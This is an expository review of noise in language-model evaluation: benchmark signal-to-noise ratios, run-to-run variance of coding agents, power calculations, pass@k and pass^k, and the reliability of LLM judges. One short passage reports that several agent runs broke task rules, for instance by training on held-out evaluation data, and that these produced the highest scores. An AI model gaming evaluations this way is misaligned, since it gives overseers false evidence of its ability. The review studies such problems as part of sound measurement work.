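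A high ratio at one model size doesn't guarantee good decisions based on models of another size. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, had a ratio of 23.8 among models with a billion parameters. But when results from models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the order of those larger models, decision accuracy was 59.7%, within the range of chance. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, had a slightly lower ratio, 21.0, but a decision accuracy of 93.0%. A developer needs the ratio at the size of the small models, because the decision is based on their results.

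The ratio also changes as models improve, so it makes little sense to publish one ratio as a fixed property of a benchmark. For SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the ratio fell from 8.7 among models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 1.95 at 32 billion, where the models' scores were much closer together. For a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion.

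Heineman and colleagues also tested how noise relates to the error of *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of small models to predict the score of a larger one. They predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters and expressed each error as a share of the true score. Benchmarks on which the large model's score varied more over its last 30 checkpoints also had larger prediction errors ($R=0.653$, $R^2=0.426$). One reason is that if the true score moves by 2% between checkpoints, a formula that comes within 1% was partly lucky. But some of the correlation may be arithmetic, because both the variation and the error are divided by the large model's score, so a low score makes both larger even if they have no other connection. For example, an error of 1.1 points was 15% of the score on a set of mathematics problems, whereas an error of 1.7 points was only 3% of the score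 on MMLU.

### Three ways to raise the ratio

The largest improvement came from changing the metric. Accuracy gives a model no credit until the correct answer becomes its first choice. *Bits per byte* measures how probable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for length:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

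Suppose the correct answer is 8 bytes long and training raises its probability from 1/16 to 1/4. Bits per byte improves from 0.5 to 0.25. If the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer, its accuracy has not changed.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
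| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |

Decision accuracy rose on 90% of benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. The last two rows show that a much higher ratio doesn't always lead to much better decisions.

Switching to bits per byte also changes what the benchmark measures. A model can assign high probability to a printed solution to a mathematics problem without being able to write one. Decision accuracy uses the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. It doesn't show that the winning corpus will produce a model that solves more problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a harder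 test on the same 25 corpora. It takes the true ranking of the corpora from the larger models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and tests how well other measurements on small models predict that ranking. A new metric therefore can't score well just by predicting its own value in larger models.

Scoring models by the probability they give the correct answer has less of an advantage as models grow. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring the same tasks in four languages, favouring setups in which scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics for models with two billion parameters, but 63% for three models with seven billion or more. Accuracy becomes more informative once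 models can do the tasks, so developers have less reason to replace it.

The second remedy is to drop noisy subtasks. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by their ratio and added them one at a time, best first. The best 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. For AutoBencher, a benchmark whose questions were written by a language model, using only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Both gains are smaller than the 7-point standard deviation from chance, and choosing subtasks because they separate the models is partly circular.

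Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of bad questions. An earlier audit of MMLU had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. With 57 subjects in total, chance alone would put about seven of them there, so the evidence for the suggestion is weak.

Adding questions did not reliably make a benchmark better. Most benchmarks improved up to about 1,000 questions, and some improved little after that. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large. AutoBencher had the most questions in the study, over 30,000, and the highest checkpoint noise.

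A noisy benchmark may be the only one that covers some ability, so dropping it can leave that ability untested. CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will do, would have added too much noise to the average in Olmo 3, so the paper leaves it out of the average and reports it separately. That seems better than discarding it.

The third and simplest remedy is to average the scores of the last several checkpoints instead of scoring only the final one. Heineman and colleagues averaged the bits-per-byte scores of the last five checkpoints for both the small and the large models. Decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, though few single benchmarks changed by more than a point. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced scaling-law error on 20 of 30 tasks. Keeping a running average over the training run made it easier to predict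 from a half-trained model which corpus would score higher at the end of training. These methods require extra scoring but no extra training, and unlike the other two remedies, they don't change the benchmark.

### A different ratio with the same name

Two projects in 2026 screened benchmarks with a "signal-to-noise ratio" that has a different formula. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) needed Portuguese benchmarks that would show progress early in training. They scored checkpoints of one existing model, SmolLM3-3B, and divided each benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation across the checkpoints. This is the reciprocal of Heineman's noise term, calculated over the whole training run instead of the end. It doesn't compare models, so it cannot show whether a benchmark separates them.

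The ratio of the mean score to the standard deviation across checkpoints also counts learning as noise. If a model never gets beyond guessing on a two-choice benchmark and scores 49, 50, 51, 50 and 50 at five checkpoints, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the ratio is 71. If the model climbs steadily through 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on another benchmark, the mean is 30, the standard deviation is 15.8 and the ratio is only 1.9.

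Something similar happened with the real benchmarks. FAQUAD NLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, had a ratio of 12.2, but its scores had almost no correlation with the amount of training (0.03). Belebele, a reading test, had a ratio of only 4.8 but a correlation of 0.95. Corrêa and colleagues limited the problem by also considering that correlation, and they sorted their ten chosen benchmarks into an easy and a hard set. The hard set had a lower average ratio than the easy set (6.1 against 24.5) but a higher average correlation with training (0.88 against 0.73). Keeping only benchmarks with a ratio above 10, which would be a reasonable threshold for Heineman's version, would have excluded the entire hard set.

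Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (*Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, 2026) used the same statistics to screen ten Hindi benchmarks on checkpoints of their own small model, and kept six. The selection still involved judgment. They describe the Hindi version of MMLU as erratic, and their model never scored as much as five points above chance on it, but they still counted it among the benchmarks that reliably track improvement.

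### What agreement between small and large models shows

Heineman and colleagues want a benchmark to detect a true difference between models, "assuming a true difference exists" in the ability it is meant to measure. Their formulas use only scores, which aren't enough to check that assumption. The usual known-groups comparison starts from a belief about which model is stronger, but here nobody specifies in advance which of the 25 corpora should produce the strongest model. A benchmark that ranked all 25 in reverse order at both model sizes would therefore still have a decision accuracy of 100%.

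High agreement does rule out chance. The corpora must have left some lasting difference in the models, and the benchmark must detect it at both sizes. That is enough for a developer who only wants a higher score on the same benchmark, but one who wants a more capable model also needs to know what the difference is. It may be familiarity with the test. Corrêa and colleagues put many multiple-choice questions into their synthetic training text because earlier work had found that practice with the format raises scores on similar tests. A corpus full of such questions could produce the highest scores among both small and large models without teaching them any more about the subject.

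Qian and colleagues show that the scoring method can change how models rank. They trained six models on different Norwegian corpora and scored them on the same classification tasks in two ways. One method had the models answer in words and counted correct answers. The other listed the options and used the probability of the right one. The methods also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the results. Kendall's $\tau$ between the final rankings was −0.6, so they ordered only 3 of the 15 pairs of models the same way. The corpus that came first under one method came last under the other. The two rankings can't both be right about which corpus is better for Norwegian, and agreement between small and large models under either method wouldn't settle the question. Qian and colleagues warn that a setup can do well on all three of their criteria while measuring a narrow capability.

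Low agreement is also ambiguous. The benchmark may be noisy, or the ranking of the corpora may really change as models grow, in which case even a perfect benchmark would show low agreement. The training settings can also cause it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of one corpus, the second with more of its duplicates removed. They used two similar values of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Training on the first version gave better results at the lower rate, and training on the second did at the higher rate, both on benchmarks and on prediction of unseen text.

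Studies of this kind usually train every model with the same fixed settings, while a company would tune its large model's settings to the corpus it chose. A benchmark can therefore have high decision accuracy under fixed settings and still lead to the wrong corpus for a tuned model. Wang and colleagues found that training the small models at a far lower learning rate than usual largely solved the problem. The ranking of 23 corpora from these small models correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters. Both rankings were based on errors in predicting unseen text, so the result doesn't show that benchmark scores would agree as closely.

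## How far coding agents' scores move between identical runs

Heineman and colleagues measured noise in the scores of a model still in training. A finished agent's score also varies between runs with the same model, tasks and software, yet most papers on agents report a score from a single attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such scores can vary on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in real software projects, where automated tests check whether the agent has fixed each one.

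They paired three models with two *scaffolds*, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one of their own, and R2E-Gym. They ran the six resulting agents at two *temperatures*. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each *token* (a word or part of one), and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token. Every agent attempted every task ten times at each temperature, which produced 60,000 *trajectories*, the full records of what the agents wrote and what the tools returned. A *round* is one run of each of the 500 tasks, so each of the 12 combinations of agent and temperature has ten rounds and ten scores.

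The best and worst rounds of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, for example, solved 19.8% of the tasks in one round and 25.2% in another. A range like this widens with more rounds, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. Across combinations, it ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate, since a measured value of 1.5 is compatible with a long-run value between about 1.0 and 2.7.

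Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier. The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none of the six agents had a smaller one than at its usual temperature. Runs can still differ at temperature 0 because the order in which a server adds numbers can vary with the hardware and with the other requests it is handling, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Temperature 0 can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym.

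### Where two identical runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In both cases, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. The probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, and eventually the commands the agent issues.

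In one case, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, whose location the model had assumed, then put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

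This shows how a trivial difference can grow, but not how often it does. The position of the first different token shows where the wording of two runs diverges, but many pairs that diverge early still reach the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they did not compare the variation on short and long tasks.

### How many rounds a small gain needs

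Suppose a developer runs one round before changing an agent and one after. If a single round's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the change did nothing, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt2\approx2.1$ points. The scores would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

The number of rounds needed depends on the gap the developer wants to detect. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test finds a real difference of a given size. For a true gap $\Delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between rounds, each agent needs

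$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

rounds. Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, so they add up to 2.80. With $\sigma=1.5$ and a gap of 2 points, the formula gives $2\times(2.80\times1.5/2)^2\approx8.8$, or nine rounds per agent. With a gap of 1 point, it gives $2\times(2.80\times1.5/1)^2\approx35.3$, or 36.

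| True gap | Rounds if σ = 0.7 | Rounds if σ = 1.5 | Rounds if σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a gap half as large with the same clarity takes four times as many rounds, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. Bjarnason and colleagues call this growth exponential in their figure captions, but the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the gap. Comparing two agents that differ by 1 point would take 36,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, more than half the number in their entire study.

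The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known and a single round gives no estimate of it. At 80% power, one in five comparisons would also miss a real gap of the stated size.

Extra rounds don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, averaging ten rounds reduces the noise between rounds from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but choosing these 500 tasks from a larger population of coding problems would still add a standard error of about 1.5 points.

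Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought together error bars, paired comparisons and sample-size planning for language-model evaluations. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) simplified the same sample-size calculation to $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, rounding $2\times2.80^2$ up to 16. They studied one task in depth rather than many. An agent had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and the score was the chance that the new program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times.

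With rule-breaking runs excluded, the median pairing's standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. Separating the two most different agents on one model would take about 66 runs of each. With roughly 150 runs of each model, the score did detect the improvement from a planned switch to a larger model in the same family, which raised it by 0.0091, about seven times the standard error. One run of each would still have favored the smaller model 28% of the time, so the same metric can pass a known-groups check with many runs and often fail it with one.

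### Averages that describe no run

The power formula needs only an average and a standard deviation, which is reasonable for a round of SWE-bench because its score adds up 500 separate results. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the ten scores were compatible with a bell curve, although ten scores can reveal only large departures from one. Scores on a single task are often far from a bell curve.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, with partial credit for each correct result. One task was to approve an expense claim in one application, record the payment in another and log the work in a third. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on it in three runs, none of them close to its average of 0.53. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. Shi and colleagues reset the software before each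 run, so leftover data cannot explain the differences. They picked these cases as illustrations, and other models were steadier. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, scored 0.10 on the expense task in all three runs.

Scores can bunch at high and low values because later steps depend on earlier ones. In a third task, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a client as a person instead of a company. That entry was worth 1 of 33 points, but four later checks required records attached to the company, so the model lost 10 points in all.

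Two agents can therefore have the same average and standard deviation but need different fixes. For example, an agent that scores 0.80 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth has the same average (0.72) and standard deviation (0.25) as one that scores 0.48 in five runs and 0.96 in the other five. The first agent works well except for an occasional failure, which a simple check and a retry might fix. The second gives mediocre results half the time. A plot with one dot per run shows the difference.

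*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* separates collapses from genuine attempts on a larger scale. In its four scientific tasks, an agent could find and operate a specialist model, such as one trained on DNA sequences. The researchers ran each of 432 configurations five times per task. The configurations varied in the model, the time limit and the information given to the agent. The researchers counted a completed run as a genuine attempt if it beat a trivial score by a set margin.

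On three of the tasks, run-to-run variation made up about 61% of the variance among all completed runs and 54% among genuine attempts. Collapses added to this variation, but most of it remained without them. On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, differences between configurations made up 29.4% of the variance among all completed runs but only 6.9% among genuine attempts, so the configurations seem to have differed mainly in how often they collapsed. The paper gives both sets of figures because keeping only runs above a certain score can bias the result.

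Collapses made up only 0.5% of completed runs on the DNA task but 53.8% on a task of estimating how far the light of galaxies has shifted toward red. On the galaxy task, about nine in ten runs collapsed when the agent received no extra information, and none did when it received a full recipe.

Unusually high scores need checking too. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a developer who kept the program with the best score would have kept one that broke the rules. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread of the averages.

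### The agent, the machines and the grader

Part of the spread between runs comes from the agent's own inconsistency, which a good metric should reveal. A metric can be stable even when the agent is inconsistent. Averaging 36 rounds reduces the standard error of a SWE-bench score from 1.5 to 0.25 points, but someone who gives the agent a problem once still faces its full inconsistency. A report should therefore include both the standard error of the average and the spread between runs of the same task, because averaging more runs reduces only the standard error.

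The machines that run the test can also change scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model under six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. At the strictest limit, the testing software stopped a task if it exceeded its memory allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. That share fell to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

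Extra memory raised the success rate partly by preventing crashes and partly by letting the agent use methods that had been impossible before. Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate showed no detectable change, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, it rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing large data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution, while others write the calculation themselves with basic tools. The right limit depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure economical programming, which a tight limit favors, or the ability to make good use of plentiful resources.

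Repeating the test on the same machines would not reveal this effect, because every round would share the same limit. The standard deviation could be small even if all the scores were several points lower than another laboratory would find. The effect's size also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, but they have not measured this. They advise skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match.

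Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its resource limits, running the tasks with more resources than they needed and then choosing limits that would not affect the scores. These include a flat time limit of eight hours. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

The third source of variation is the grader, whose effect can be isolated by rescoring saved outputs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained and rescored programs that agents had delivered, the scores moved by about 0.0002, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs. Nearly all the spread therefore came from the agents and the online services that ran their models. A language model used as a judge can add much more variation. A grader can also make the same error in every run, which doesn't add to the spread. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in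 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points.

### Why the ICC depends on the tasks

Mustahsan and colleagues' ICC, which treats each task as a group, is meant to summarize an agent's consistency in one number. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require an agent to combine facts from several documents. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. The variation within tasks includes more than the agent's inconsistency, because a language model judged the answers and any run longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

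The ICC also rises when the tasks vary more in difficulty. If an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, the tasks don't differ in difficulty, so all the variance is between runs and the ICC is 0. Suppose we add 50 tasks that the agent always solves and 50 that it never solves. Accuracy is still 50%, and the agent's results on the original tasks vary as much as before. But half of the variance is now between tasks, so the ICC is 0.5. Mustahsan and colleagues would call the reliability poor in the first case and moderate in the second. They acknowledge that a low ICC can come from tasks that are too similar in difficulty.

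This complicates their comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA's hardest level, where they read GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency. When results are simply right or wrong, the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the overall accuracy, and the share due to differences between runs is $1-ICC$. This gives a run-to-run variance of about 0.043 for GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, and about 0.091 for GPT-5, with 44.2% and 0.629. GPT-5's results on a given question varied about twice as much because GPT-4o failed most questions every time. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the variance within tasks next to the ICC, which would show this difference.

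### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two other measures describe what inconsistency means for a user. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a task that an agent solves with probability $p$, with independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=p^k.$$

For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, they diverge quickly.

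| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.8% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a check can identify the successful attempt, such as coding with a good set of tests. Without such a check, the user has several answers and no way to know which is right. Pass^k suits tasks where every attempt has consequences, such as issuing refunds to customers.

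In practice, testers estimate both from a limited number of runs. If the agent solved a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates are the shares of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain at least one success or only successes:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Ten runs of a task contain 120 possible sets of three. If seven runs succeed, 35 of those sets contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 29.2% and pass@3 is 99.2%. A benchmark's pass^3 and pass@3 are the averages over its tasks.

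A benchmark average of 70% doesn't determine pass@$k$ or pass^$k$. If an agent always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both stay at 70% however large $k$ is. Ranking agents by pass^$k$ can therefore reverse their order by average score. An agent that solves every task 70% of the time has a higher average than one that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. But its pass^5, the chance that it solves a task in all five runs, is 16.8%, compared with 60% for the other agent.

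Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was stronger and steadier, solving 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

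### Whether better agents are more consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, the gap between pass@k and pass^k was substantial for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The summary suggests that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a problem.

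Part of the pattern may come from the formula. Rabanser and colleagues calculate *outcome consistency* from each task's success rate $\hat p_t$ over repeated runs. For $T$ tasks, their formula is equivalent to

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[1-4\,\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)\bigr].$$

A task contributes 1 to this metric if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of either 70% or 30% gives 0.16. On any single task, the metric depends only on the success rate, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. If an agent's success rate on a task improves from 10% to 50%, its score drops from 0.64 to 0.

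A weak model can therefore look consistent because it reliably fails. The GAIA variances calculated above would give GPT-4o an outcome consistency of about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.63, the opposite order from their ICCs. Outcome consistency is only one part of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, which also covers the agent's sequence of actions and its use of time and money, so reliable failure can't explain all of their results. Reporting pass^k alongside outcome consistency helps distinguish reliable success from reliable failure, because an agent that fails every time has an outcome consistency of 1 but a pass^k of 0.

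## What a panel of nine judges showed about adding more tasks

Automated tests graded most of the agents in the previous section. Essays and explanations have no such tests, so a language model usually judges them, and the scores depend partly on which model is the judge. Developers often add tasks when scores are too noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much this helps and found that, with a single judge, reliability has a limit that adding tasks cannot raise.

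The study covers about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, which are 14 models with three different prompts each. Each of the nine judges scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, using the same general rubric. The tasks came from three popular benchmarks. Anand sampled 42 tasks from MT-Bench (80 two-turn conversations), 17 from Arena-Hard (500 difficult user requests) and 32 from AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions), plus 30 tasks selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

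### The parts of a score

*Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests of people, splits the variance of scores by source.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One system writes better answers overall |
| Task | Every system does badly on a hard task |
| Judge | One judge is strict with every system |
| System by task | One system is unusually good at algebra |
| System by judge | One judge likes a particular system's style, whatever the task |
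| Task by judge | One judge is strict about algebra, whoever answers |
| System by task by judge | One judge overrates one system's answer to one task |
| Residual | The same judge gives the same answer a 3 and later a 4 |

A strict judge or a hard task lowers every system's score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between systems that share the same judges and tasks. Only the parts that differ between systems cause errors. With $n_t$ tasks, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ calls to each judge per answer, the error variance of a system's average score is

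$$\sigma_\delta^2=\frac{\sigma_{st}^2}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_{stj}^2}{n_t n_j}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_j n_r},$$

where $s$, $t$ and $j$ stand for system, task and judge, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual. The generalizability coefficient and the minimum detectable difference follow from it:

$$G=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\delta^2},\qquad \text{MDD}=1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

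With a multiplier of 1.96, a real gap equal to the MDD would reach significance about half the time. To reach the 80% power used in the previous section, the gap would have to be 1.43 times the MDD.

Anand trusts the MDD more than the coefficient. The coefficient depends on $\sigma_s^2$, which is hard to estimate from 42 systems, while the MDD doesn't use it.

### Why more tasks stop helping

The system-by-judge term is the only term in the error variance that isn't divided by the number of tasks. Suppose one judge prefers system A to system B by 0.5 points on average, and another prefers B by 0.1. More tasks would make both figures more precise, but someone who used only the first judge wouldn't learn that the second disagrees.

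With one judge and an ever larger number of tasks, every other error term shrinks to zero, and the coefficient approaches

$$\lim_{n_t\to\infty}G=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

For MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.72. The system-by-judge variance is therefore $(1-0.6)/0.6$, or two thirds, of the system variance. With unlimited tasks and $n_j$ judges, the coefficient would be

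$$G=\frac{1}{1+\frac{2}{3n_j}},$$

which is 0.75 for two judges and 0.818 for three. Three judges would therefore be enough to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold for good reliability.

With 30 tasks, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 takes 25 judges. That coefficient requires the error variance to be at most a quarter of the system variance. The system variance on MT-Bench is 0.044, so the limit is 0.011. The system-by-task variance is 0.286, which contributes 0.0095 when spread over 30 tasks, and adding judges doesn't reduce it. That leaves about 0.0015 for all the terms that adding judges does reduce. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the system-by-task term would fall to 0.0036, and by the same formula five judges would be enough.

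The figure of 25 therefore results as much from having few tasks as from having few judges. Anand recommends adding judges before tasks, which is good advice for someone with one judge and hundreds of tasks. But in the paper's own calculation of the best design for a given number of judge calls on MT-Bench, both increase as the number of calls grows. For 120 calls per system, the best design is 30 tasks and four judges. For 1,080 calls, it is 108 tasks and ten judges. The best design never called the same judge twice on the same answer.

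Adding tasks can also make an ordinary confidence interval more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Each judge used five wordings of the prompt. With 100 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from that one judge and wording.

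### How the ceiling depends on the judges, systems and rubric

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old model and a second copy of another judge that was accessed through a different provider. Anand added these three to study disagreement between judges, and acknowledges that nobody would choose them for a real evaluation. The main results therefore use only the other six, which are current models of three sizes from two companies.

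| Task set | MDD, nine-judge panel | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, from nine | Judges needed, from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened tasks | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |

The MDDs are in points on the 0-to-5 scale and assume 30 tasks, one judge and one call. The last two columns show how many judges it takes to reach 0.8 with 30 tasks and three calls each.

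With the six current judges, three of the four task sets have ceilings above 0.8, but one judge isn't always enough in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, the ceiling is 0.829, but reaching 0.8 with 30 tasks takes three judges. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they rest on only 17 tasks.

The results also depend on which systems are compared. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from giving the same model different prompts. When Anand compared models instead of combinations of model and prompt, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Strong models are also harder to tell apart. Systems ranked next to each other in the top ten differed by about 0.01 points on average, and a single judge put them in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time.

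Better instructions for the judges raised the ceiling without more calls. Anand repeated the MT-Bench experiment with the benchmark's own prompt, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, tasks and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed with 30 tasks fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

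Choosing different tasks can help too. To build the screened set, Anand had a judge from outside the panel score five systems on 71 candidate tasks, and kept the 38 with the largest variance between systems. The main study used 30 of them. System variance on those 30 was about ten times that on MT-Bench, but using this as evidence that the tasks are good risks circularity, because they were selected for separating systems. The interaction terms also grew, and Arena-Hard had a higher nine-judge ceiling without this screening.

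The screened tasks have the largest MDD in the table because they spread the systems over 2.63 points, against 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the spread between systems, their MDD is smaller than MT-Bench's, at 1.77 standard deviations against 2.67. So MDDs in points are useful for judging a gain on one benchmark but not for ranking benchmarks.

### Most published gains are smaller than the detectable difference

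Anand also collected the main improvements that papers had reported on benchmarks with language-model judges. Sixty were on scales that could be converted to a range of 0 to 5, and their median was 0.28 points, less than half the smallest MDD in the table. The seventeen on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17, and all were below 0.54, the MDD for one judge and all 80 questions.

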